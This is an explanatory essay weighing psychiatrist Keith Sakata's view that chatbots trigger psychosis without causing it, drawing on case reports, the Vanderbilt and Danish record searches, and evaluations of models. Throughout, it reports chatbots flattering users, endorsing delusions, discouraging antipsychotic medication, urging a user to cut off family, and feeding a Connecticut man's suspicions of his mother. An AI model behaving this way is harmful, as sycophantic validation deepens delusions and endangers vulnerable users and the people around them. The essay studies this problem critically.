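# Keith Sakata's view that AI chatbots trigger psychosis but do not cause it

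## What Sakata reported about twelve hospitalized patients

AI psychosis is the popular name for psychosis or delusions linked to heavy use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is not a diagnosis. The phrase spread on social media in the summer of 2025, mostly in stories from users and their families. On August 11, Keith Sakata, a hospital psychiatrist then in training at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wrote in a thread on X that he had seen twelve people hospitalized that year after "losing touch with reality because of AI".

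In two later posts in the thread, Sakata withdrew much of the causal claim that "because" suggests. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, AI does not cause psychosis but "unmasks" it. He added that most of the people he had seen had "other stressors", including sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes. Dupré repeated the distinction in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, a report for the technology site Futurism, along with Sakata's phrase that AI was the trigger "but not the gun".

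Two of Sakata's statements in the thread are hard to reconcile. In ordinary English, "because of AI" means that chatbots caused the twelve hospitalizations. In his later posts, he says that other factors contributed, and he may also mean that they contributed more than chatbots did. Which reading fits better depends a good deal on who the patients were and what else was going on in their lives.

### The terms

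Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality, shown by delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thinking. A delusion is a false belief that evidence does not shift. Psychosis is a symptom, not a disease, and many things can bring it on. Sakata listed drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever and conditions like schizophrenia in a Washington Post article that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). A vulnerability is anything of this kind that raises a person's risk before a chatbot is involved.

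The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies the popular label both to people who develop delusions in association with heavy chatbot use and to people whose existing delusions deepen. Someone in the first group might have stayed well without the chatbot, while someone in the second was already ill. Readers cannot tell from a headline about "AI psychosis", or from the count of twelve patients alone, which of the two happened.

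### Sakata's position

Sakata was a psychiatry resident, a qualified doctor doing the years of supervised hospital work that come before independent practice as a specialist. Press reports often called him, less exactly, a research psychiatrist. UCSF's *Current Residents*, the psychiatry department's roster for 2025–26, lists him in the fourth-year class, due to finish in 2026. The 2026–27 roster no longer includes him.

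He also worked with the companies that build chatbots. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, an interview from the same month as the thread, describes him red-teaming language models (deliberately trying to draw out harmful answers so that developers can fix the weakness) and advising on safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers run on their models. According to TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave two days after the thread, he also advised an addiction-recovery startup. This background probably made him quicker than most ward psychiatrists to ask patients about ChatGPT, which helps explain why he noticed a pattern. It is also a reason to be cautious about how common the pattern is elsewhere.

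### The patients

The public details about the twelve come from the thread and from interviews over the following months. All of them were ill enough for a psychiatric ward. Slow Boring reports that they had severe psychotic symptoms, had gone through medical screening before admission, and made up a relatively small fraction of the people Sakata treats. They were isolated young and middle-aged adults, according to *AI Psychosis*, a glossary entry from the Association of Health Care Journalists that draws on Sakata's interview with Mashable. Some may have first turned to a chatbot to explore a complex problem or question.

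Most of the twelve patients told Sakata about their chatbot use and showed him the conversations on their phones; one brought a printout. In the remaining cases, he told the Post, relatives said that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. This is better evidence than a doctor's hunch, because for most of the patients Sakata could look at some of what they had typed and what the chatbot had answered.

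Medscape, a news service for physicians, gave a fuller account in a December 2025 article, available as a blog repost in Awesome Capital's *AI Psychosis* (2025). It reported that the patients had all used chatbots in a long and immersive way, with hundreds of messages back and forth. One conversation about quantum mechanics "started out normally", Sakata said, and ended up as "something almost religious". Sakata also gathered information from families, roommates and the clinicians who saw the patients outside hospital. This is normal practice in psychiatry, since people with delusions often can't give a reliable account of how the delusions began.

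According to the same article, symptoms in several cases seemed to intensify over only a few days of sustained chatbot use. A first episode, meaning the first time a person is treated for psychotic symptoms, usually develops much more slowly. Medscape cites a Yale University study in which an average of about 22 months passed between the earliest changes and a full psychotic episode.

Sakata's "few days" and Yale's 22 months measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that chatbots greatly speed up psychosis. The Yale figure runs from the first faint changes to the full episode. Sakata's figure covers a period in which symptoms got worse, and a patient could have been declining for a year or more before that. In a video report by Kaylee Carey for Straight Arrow News, Sakata says the patients "started to already have early signs of psychosis" before AI got involved. Several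 other factors on his list, including drugs and lost sleep, can also set off psychosis without a chatbot. A fast decline could therefore come from chatbots speeding up psychosis or from something like several sleepless nights on stimulants.

### What else was going on in the patients' lives

The reports differ both on what the other risk factors were and on how many of the twelve had them.

| Source | Other factors named | Share of patients |
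|---|---|---|
| Sakata's thread | Sleep loss, drugs, mood episodes | "Most" |
| Slow Boring | Mental illness, substance use, pregnancy, infection | "Many" |
| Carey | Sleep loss, a mood disorder, drug use | "All" |
| Medscape | Recent job loss, alcohol, stimulants, a mood disorder | "Some" |

Medscape adds that stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before symptoms escalated. Sakata reported the job losses, alcohol and stimulants in an essay for Futurism, where he wrote that "AI was not the only thing at play with these patients."

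The lists are compatible, since a patient can be sleepless, newly unemployed and drinking at once, and Sakata presumably gave each interviewer different examples. "Most" and "all" are harder to reconcile. If all twelve had a known vulnerability, the group includes nobody who was well before using a chatbot. If only most did, there may have been one or two patients for whom Sakata found no other explanation, and they would be the most interesting people in the group. "Most" is more reliable because the thread is in Sakata's own words, while "all" is a reporter's paraphrase. Both may also be imprecise, since "stressors" and "vulnerabilities" are not quite the same thing and Sakata has not published a list of which patient had which.

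The reports also don't include how much each factor raised a patient's risk of psychosis. One bad week of sleep and long-standing bipolar disorder would both count as vulnerabilities, but a psychiatrist would be far less surprised by psychosis in the patient with bipolar disorder.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that Sakata had treated three more people with the same problem as outpatients, bringing the total to fifteen. Almost nothing about these three cases is public. They suggest that the pattern is not confined to people sick enough for a locked ward, though three is a very small sample.

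### The Connecticut transcripts

Sakata has also commented on a case outside his own practice, about which more is public than about any of the twelve patients. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 on a 56-year-old man in Connecticut who lived with his mother and talked at length with ChatGPT. Augustin (2025) retells the case in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, a short German review of the first cases. The man had a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt. His use of ChatGPT was unremarkable at first but grew more delusional within a few months. When he wrote that he felt watched, ChatGPT replied that he was right to feel that way.

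One exchange was about a printer he shared with his mother. It blinked, and he suspected that someone was using it to spy on him. His mother got angry when he switched it off. ChatGPT described her anger as disproportionate and consistent with someone protecting a surveillance device. According to police, the man killed his mother and himself on August 5, 2025.

Sakata read the transcripts and described a typical course of psychosis, with feelings of persecution and religious delusions. The printer exchange, though, has no real counterpart in older cases where people believed that a radio or television was sending them messages, because the chatbot replied to the user's theory about his mother with an argument supporting it.

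The transcripts are limited evidence about causes because they contain only the man's messages and the chatbot's replies. They can't show how much he was drinking that month, or what he would have come to believe about the printer if he had never opened the app. Like the twelve patients, he had a serious vulnerability before the chatbot played a role, but his decline took months rather than days.

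### What one doctor's caseload can show

According to TBPN Digest, Sakata stressed that the twelve were his own patients, not a count for the whole hospital system. A caseload like this is useful as a warning. A doctor who sees the same unusual problem a dozen times in a year should report it, and much of medicine's knowledge of side effects began with such reports.

Sakata's report on twelve patients can't show whether chatbots make psychosis more likely. Answering that requires knowing how many heavy chatbot users became psychotic and how many did not, along with the same two counts for people who use chatbots little or not at all. Sakata's patients belong to the first count, and they are only the ones that one resident saw. His report has no comparison group and no count of patients who arrived on the ward that year with equally severe sleep loss or mood episodes but had not used a chatbot.

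The missing numbers matter because chatbot use is so common. Medscape reports that more than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT in November 2025, and cites RAND data in which 22 percent of young adults aged 18 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice. Those are also the peak years for psychosis to begin. Any psychiatrist who admits young patients would therefore see many chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis. The best reply to this objection is that sending hundreds of messages about one idea is far from ordinary use, but showing that this difference matters would require a count of equally obsessive users who stayed well.

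The number could also be too low. Sakata told Slow Boring that clinicians need to start asking about AI use the way they ask about alcohol or sleep, which implies that most weren't asking. Patients would not be counted if their doctors never asked and their families didn't know about their AI use.

The order of events is also unclear. Augustin points out that psychotic symptoms may arise independently and lead a person to use AI more intensively. Someone in a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal and is full of grand ideas, and can turn to a chatbot at four in the morning, when friends are unavailable. The hundreds of messages such a person sends could be a sign of the illness, a cause of its worsening, or both. Augustin prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because causation remains unconfirmed.

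Sakata does not appear to have published the twelve cases as a case series. Doing so would reduce some of this uncertainty, because a case series sets out each patient's history, drug tests, diagnosis and timeline so that other doctors can challenge the interpretation. Others have since produced more formal evidence. Psychiatrists at UCSF have described a single patient in a peer-reviewed journal, and *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, searched more than three years of clinical notes for mentions of AI instead of relying on one doctor's observations.

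Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists behind the single case, calls the question of which came first a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, which describes a joint study with Stanford University. Complete, dated chat logs can show whether the strange belief appeared before or after the long nights of messages, and most of Sakata's twelve patients had chatbot conversations on their phones when they came into hospital.

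## Why Sakata calls the chatbot a trigger and not the cause

Sakata's best argument is that hundreds of millions of people talk to ChatGPT every week, and very few of them lose touch with reality. Most of his patients also had other risk factors. They used much the same product as everyone else, so the difference probably lay in them and not in the software. This distinction also matters for treatment, because a doctor who blames the app may overlook bipolar disorder, which the patient will still have after deleting the app.

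The argument explains who falls ill better than it explains why they fall ill at a particular time. Explaining the timing requires an account of what a chatbot does to someone who is already vulnerable, which Sakata gave in the thread.

### The feedback loop

Sakata described the brain as working in a cycle of predicting what will happen, checking the prediction against reality and updating its beliefs. On this account, psychosis is a failure of the last step. Suppose a man believes that the people in a van outside are watching him, and then the van drives away for good. Most people would drop the idea or hold it less firmly, but a man in a psychotic state may decide that the people left because he had spotted them.

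Other people normally do a lot of the checking. A sister says that the van belongs to a plumber, or a friend gets bored and changes the subject. Chatbots are worse at this, partly because developers train them on human ratings. People often rate agreement highly, so the training favors answers that agree.

Sakata compared the chatbot to a mirror, but it can also add to the user's belief. It predicts its next words from the words already in the conversation, so if the conversation keeps mentioning surveillance vans, the chatbot is more likely to mention more of them. "You talk to it long enough, it starts to hallucinate, too," Sakata told Slow Boring.

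A chatbot is available at all hours, never gets tired and costs far less than therapy. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarizes, Sakata said psychosis thrives when reality "stops pushing back".

Long conversations of this kind are fairly new. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the original ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words of a conversation, so it soon lost track of what the user had said earlier. Some newer models can take in hundreds of times as much, and several keep personal details from one conversation to the next. A user can now return to the same theory for weeks without explaining it again.

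Sakata's account contains two different failures. The first is that the brain no longer updates its beliefs properly, whatever the person hears. If so, a blunt and honest chatbot might not have helped much. The second is that the person hears only agreement, even though their brain may update perfectly well. In that case, the chatbot is a large part of the problem.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates only the second failure. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she says which way she leans, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence.

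An impartial chatbot almost never left her 99 percent sure of the false claim. This happened significantly more often with a chatbot that flattered her in about one round in ten, and in half of the conversations with one that flattered her every round. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still pick the facts that suited her. Warning her about flattery also helped only partly.

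The simulated user isn't psychotic. Honest evidence would change her mind, which it wouldn't do if she had a delusion, and she has no relatives or newspapers to consult. Still, the simulation shows that a false belief can grow to near certainty even in someone who updates correctly on the evidence she gets. The growth of a false belief during a long chat therefore doesn't prove that the user was already ill, though readers might infer this from Sakata's account.

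### Delusions that borrow from their era

Sakata also argued that delusions take their material from the culture around them. Patients once believed that the CIA was watching them, later that the television was sending them messages, and now they have delusions about ChatGPT. Nobody concludes that television caused those earlier illnesses. If ChatGPT also supplies only the theme of a delusion, a patient who had never used it would have had the same episode with a different theme.

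This explains well why delusions now feature chatbots, but it is less convincing as an argument that chatbots play no other role. Radios and televisions never argued for a patient's theory, whereas ChatGPT did in the case of the printer in Connecticut. Hamilton Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, makes the same objection in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

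Sakata seems to accept this, because he also compared the problem to folie à deux, a delusion shared by two people. In the textbook case, one person falls ill first, and someone close to them, often with few other contacts, adopts the belief. In Slow Boring, Sakata described a more equal version, in which two people with early delusions "interact and reinforce each other".

The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot has no illness to treat and the user usually brings the first odd idea. But the partner in folie à deux contributes much more to the delusion than a television does. Doctors often separate the two people because they think contact sustains the delusion. If chatbots resemble such a partner, they supply more than a theme. Sakata's two comparisons therefore differ on how much chatbots contribute.

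In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use the folie à deux comparison to describe a loop that can start with the user's symptoms or with the chatbot. They describe this pathway as raising risk and do not treat AI as the single cause.

### Research on agreeable chatbots

Sakata supported the training step with a study by the AI company Anthropic. He dated it to October 2024, but it came out in October 2023 and tested models of that period, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Its results support much of what he said, with some qualifications.

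Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They used a language model to label the answers for 23 features, then looked at which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percent.

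In another test, crowd-workers saw a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it helpfully and one that agreed with it persuasively. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for hard misconceptions. They were also judging someone else's mistake, and a person attached to their own theory would presumably be less patient with a correction.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three sets of human ratings, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. Human ratings can therefore make a chatbot more flattering, but how much depends on the data and how developers use it.

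One example of the push going wrong is the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that was "holding sycophancy in check". This strongly supports Sakata's point about training on approval, but an update that lasted a few days can't account for twelve hospitalizations over a year.

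Nicholls and colleagues tested whether later models respond better to delusions. One researcher held a long conversation with ChatGPT while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none, part or all of that conversation, followed by a worrying message, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety. Risk included accepting or building on the delusion, and safety meant challenging it or pointing Lee towards help.

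| Model | Released | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Only two of the four newer models did better than GPT-4o, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation, while Claude and GPT-5.2 became more likely to intervene. Grok did badly from the start, telling Lee to block his family's texts and change his phone number when he proposed cutting them off in a first message.

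Lee is fictional, but in *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 real people who reported psychological harm. They replayed parts of these to a range of models and had another model judge the new replies. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 15.6 percent of replies, compared with about 50 percent for GPT-4o. The rate for the older GPT-4 Turbo was 32.3 percent, so OpenAI's models got worse with GPT-4o and had improved by GPT-5.4.

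Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 more likely to go along with delusions, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that they made GPT-5.2 less likely to do so. The difference may be that Lee's delusion was easier to recognize by the end than the messier beliefs of real users.

Both studies support the mechanism, but they also show that chatbots don't have to work that way. Two people with the same vulnerability could get very different replies depending on which model they used, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in outcome entirely to the user. However, the studies measured only what chatbots write, and neither followed vulnerable people to see whether better replies prevented an episode.

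### Four meanings of "trigger"

Even if chatbots reinforce delusions, that could mean several things for a particular patient. Sakata told Slow Boring that AI isn't causing psychosis but is "accelerating and intensifying the severity". In the thread, he said it "unmasks" psychosis and is the trigger. These descriptions cover at least four separate claims about what would have happened if the patient had never used a chatbot.

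| What the chatbot did | Without the chatbot | Did it help cause the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the theme | The same episode, about something else | No |
| Made an episode worse | A milder episode | No, but it caused some of the harm |
| Brought an episode forward | The episode, at a later date | Yes, it affected the timing |
| Set off a new episode | No episode | Yes |

"Unmasks" could describe the theme or the timing of an episode. "Intensifying" describes a worse episode, and "accelerating" an earlier or faster one. "Trigger" fits most naturally in the last two rows. A loaded gun can sit in a drawer for years, and pulling the trigger is one of the causes of the shot. Taken literally, Sakata's image makes the chatbot a cause of psychosis, but only in someone who is already vulnerable.

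In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma says that chatbots might make an episode worse or bring it on earlier, but that heavy chatbot use might instead be only a sign of the illness, a possibility Augustin also raised. Sarma compares such use to the many showers that one of his patients with bipolar disorder takes during manic episodes.

### Sole causes and contributing causes

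Epidemiologists, who study disease across populations, have a standard way to think about causes that produce a disease only in combination. *Educational note*, a primer on types of causes, traces it to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who in 1976 described disease as the result of a set of component causes. No component is enough by itself, and the set can differ from patient to patient.

*The causal pie model* adapts an everyday example from Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is turned on, a power grid and a power source. If any of the five is missing, the room goes dark. Each therefore accounts for 100 percent of the light, and the five shares add up to 500 percent.

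Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder sleeps badly, takes stimulants and spends three nights discussing a revelation with ChatGPT, and that she would have stayed well if any one of these had been missing. Each is then a contributing cause, and the stimulants don't make the chatbot any less of one. If a patient had "other stressors", the chatbot wasn't the sole cause, but it may still have made a difference.

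By the stricter standard, hardly anything causes psychosis. Many people lose sleep or take stimulants without becoming psychotic, yet Sakata lists sleep deprivation and drug use among the things that can bring it on. He hasn't explained why a chatbot should have to meet a higher standard than sleep deprivation.

An example with invented numbers shows how chatbots can contribute to psychosis without being its sole cause. Suppose 1,000 vulnerable people use chatbots heavily, and 30 of them have a psychotic episode over a year, but only 20 would have had one if chatbots did not exist. Chatbots are then a contributing cause of ten episodes but the sole cause of none, since everyone in the group was already vulnerable.

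Those ten are a third of the total. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction. *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease* (Rosen, 2013) defines it as the proportion of disease in a population that a risk factor accounts for. The number of people affected could be higher than ten. If chatbots kept two people well by giving them company at night, they must have contributed to twelve other episodes for the total to rise by ten. They may also have made some of the remaining episodes happen sooner.

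If one psychiatrist admitted all 30 patients, each would have a vulnerability and many strange chatbot conversations, and the psychiatrist couldn't tell which ten would have stayed well without chatbots. The ward could look the same if the number without chatbots were 30 instead of 20, in which case chatbots would have added no episodes. So Sakata's observation that his patients had other risk factors can't settle whether chatbots helped to cause their episodes.

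Futurism's *Losing Touch* reports that Sakata also wrote in the thread that "we're all vulnerable", which he called the "uncomfortable truth". He may mean only that anyone could become psychotic under enough strain, which is reasonable. But if everyone is vulnerable, saying that chatbots harm only vulnerable people excludes nobody. That claim becomes useful when doctors can predict who is at higher risk, and by how much.

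### The cigarette comparison

Sakata told Slow Boring that AI works like cigarettes, which don't give every smoker lung cancer but do raise the risk. This is a sensible way to think about chatbots, but it doesn't support his statement that AI isn't causing psychosis. Doctors call smoking a cause of lung cancer even though most smokers never get it, so the comparison supports only the claim that AI is not the sole cause of psychosis.

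It also goes beyond the evidence on chatbots. Researchers could call smoking a cause because they compared cancer rates in large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers over many years. The European Union food safety agency's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* notes that work on smoking and lung cancer helped drive the modern theory of causes in epidemiology. Sakata had no comparable figures for chatbots when he made the comparison.

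The most defensible version of Sakata's view is narrower than the claim that chatbots trigger psychosis but do not cause it. In this version, chatbots alone were probably not enough to produce psychosis in most of the people he saw, but they may well have contributed to some of the episodes. Sakata's advice makes most sense if he believes both of these things.

### Seat belts and questions about AI use

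Sakata wants regulation and better guardrails, meaning built-in limits on what a chatbot does in risky conversations, rather than a ban. "We don't ban cars because of crashes," he told Slow Boring. "We add seat belts." Such guardrails are worth having only if chatbots make at least some episodes worse, earlier or more frequent.

According to TBPN Digest, Sakata has proposed, among other things, that AI companies run a second AI system that watches for people thousands of prompts into an increasingly incoherent exchange and steps in with a reality check. Moore and colleagues found that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards, which is a good reason to try this. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that relying on accurate facts or a warning label alone would be a mistake.

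Sakata also advises developers to find out why people come to a product, plan for warning signs such as talk of self-harm, and direct users toward therapists and other people instead of more time with the AI. He concedes that this is harder for a general chatbot, which people use for anything from homework to breakups. He advises worried families to keep up human relationships, watch for paranoia or disordered thinking, and call emergency services or the 988 crisis line if someone is in immediate danger.

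Like Sakata, Olisaeloka and colleagues want clinicians to ask about AI use as routinely as they ask about alcohol or sleep. Besides hours of use, they want clinicians to ask what patients use the chatbot for, how much they trust it, and whether they use it most on sleepless nights, while intoxicated or under acute stress.

Sarma's group at UCSF is developing a questionnaire along these lines, modeled on the ones doctors use for depression and alcohol. The questions cover whether patients can still finish tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to family and friends, and whether they believe it has feelings.

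## Whether chatbots can start psychosis in people who were well

Sakata thinks chatbots can trigger psychosis, but only in people who are already vulnerable. Some psychiatrists suspect that heavy chatbot use is often just a sign that a person is already falling ill. Others think chatbots may bring on delusions even in people with no clear tendency toward them.

### The rival positions

Karthik Sarma illustrates the first view with a patient whose many showers are a sign of mania, not a cause of it, but he treats that view as only one possibility. In the fall 2026 interview with UCSF Magazine, he said a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors, "but we don't know for sure".

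John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, is also doubtful. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says the news led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. This is weak evidence against a small effect, because patients may not mention chatbots and doctors may not ask. A large effect, though, would probably have brought more psychotic patients into clinics whether or not anyone asked about ChatGPT.

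People usually trace the opposing view to Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark. But according to *Chatbots and delusions*, a later article, his 2023 warning concerned only people prone to psychosis and was speculation at the time, which makes it close to Sakata's view. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) extend Østergaard's reasoning, suggesting that chatbots could in theory induce delusions in people who are not clearly prone to psychosis, because users treat a chatbot as a person and it rarely contradicts them.

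### Ms. A

Pierre and Sarma, but not Sakata, are among the four UCSF psychiatrists who described the single patient mentioned earlier, Ms. A. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant and had never been manic or psychotic. She had worked with language models and understood them well, but had never used a chatbot.

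After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions, but also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night, giving the chatbot details about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and said "You're not crazy" as she grew more convinced.

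Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis and possible bipolar disorder.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for a form of therapy. ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

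Pierre and colleagues interpret the case in two ways. The chatbot's role may have been coincidental, since the delusions came back in the relapse largely without its encouragement. But the logs from before the first admission suggest that its role was more than coincidental, because ChatGPT helped to form the belief in a way that a radio or television could not.

We can't tell from Ms. A's history which reading is right. Before both episodes she had lost sleep, taken a stimulant and used a chatbot heavily, and before the second she had also stopped her antipsychotic. The relapse doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause of the first episode, because a delusion that ChatGPT helped to create could return later without its help.

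### Other patients with no history of psychosis

Several other reports describe people with no earlier psychosis, but most of them had an obvious risk factor. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours over six nights.

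ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he took at the event the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. His refusal of the antipsychotic is stronger evidence that the chatbot harmed his treatment, but it doesn't show how the illness began.

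*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone. The messages began three months before she reached the emergency department, and some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. Fever with confusion can be a sign of a physical illness affecting the brain, so the cause is uncertain even with a long, dated record of the chats.

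A Danish case from 2025 is much harder to explain by other risk factors. A man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights. While writing his master's thesis, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported these beliefs. He became manic, and his family took him to hospital.

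Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. He is sure the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, although they admit they can't know. He had been under strain, with a relative dying, both parents newly ill and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. A first manic episode in someone's twenties is also not unusual. Still, he was well by any ordinary definition before he began his long conversations with ChatGPT, so Sakata's claim fits his case only if ordinary stress counts as a vulnerability.

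### The Vanderbilt records

Case reports tend to describe striking cases, so they can't show how often chatbots play each role. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and two researchers read the notes and removed irrelevant matches.

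That left 73 patients. The team put 28 in an "AI psychosis" group, meaning that chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

The team then sorted the 28 patients with AI psychosis by what the chatbot did, using a classification by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous.

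| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Sakata's "trigger" has no category of its own. A man with bipolar disorder might be stable for years and then fall ill after using a chatbot every night for a week. The chatbot would not be a catalyst, because he wasn't previously healthy, and he had no symptoms for it to amplify. In the Harvard interview, Torous discusses a similar patient, who is managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. He describes that chatbot as "more in an amplifier role". Some of Vanderbilt's 18 amplifier cases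 may therefore be triggers in Sakata's sense, but the published figures don't show how many.

It is also unclear which cases "catalyst" covers. The Vanderbilt definition requires a previously healthy person, while Torous requires only that the person have no history of psychotic illness. Ms. A would meet Torous's definition but not Vanderbilt's, because she had depression and ADHD.

For 17 of the 28 patients, this was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. The team classed only three patients as catalyst cases, however, so the number of first episodes may not be evidence that chatbots start psychosis. At least seven of the first-episode patients must have been in the amplifier group, meaning the researchers thought symptoms were present before the chatbot made them worse. Most of the 17 had also had psychiatric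 problems of some kind, since 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication.

Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, has an explanation that partly supports both positions. Early psychosis is confusing, and people in it are "hungry for answers", as she put it in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). By her explanation, the illness would lead people to the chatbot, as Sarma suspects, and the chatbot's answers would make the illness worse.

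A more mundane possible explanation for the high share of first episodes is that doctors usually take a fuller history from a new patient than from someone they have treated for ten years. They are therefore more likely to learn that a new patient used ChatGPT and to write it down.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86 percent) entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that covers a little over half of the study. This could be because an unusually flattering model did more harm, but it could also be because more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of AI psychosis. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation.

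The results fit the idea of chatbots as an "amplifier" of psychosis, but they are a weaker test of whether chatbots "trigger" it. The fit is partly due to selection, because the group included only patients whose psychosis had been worsened by chatbot use. We can probably learn little from the absence of "coauthor" cases, since doctors' notes rarely record how a story developed over hundreds of messages.

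### How common it is

The 28 people in the Vanderbilt group make up 0.013 percent of everyone who received mental health care there. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search by Østergaard's group in Denmark. Among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, the group found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, including 11 with delusions. Those 11 are about 0.02 percent of the patients, close to the Vanderbilt figure.

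Both searches could find only what clinicians had written down, and Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also accepts that the study doesn't show a direct causal link and that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise over time. Everyone in the Danish study was a psychiatric patient, so it provides little evidence about people who were well.

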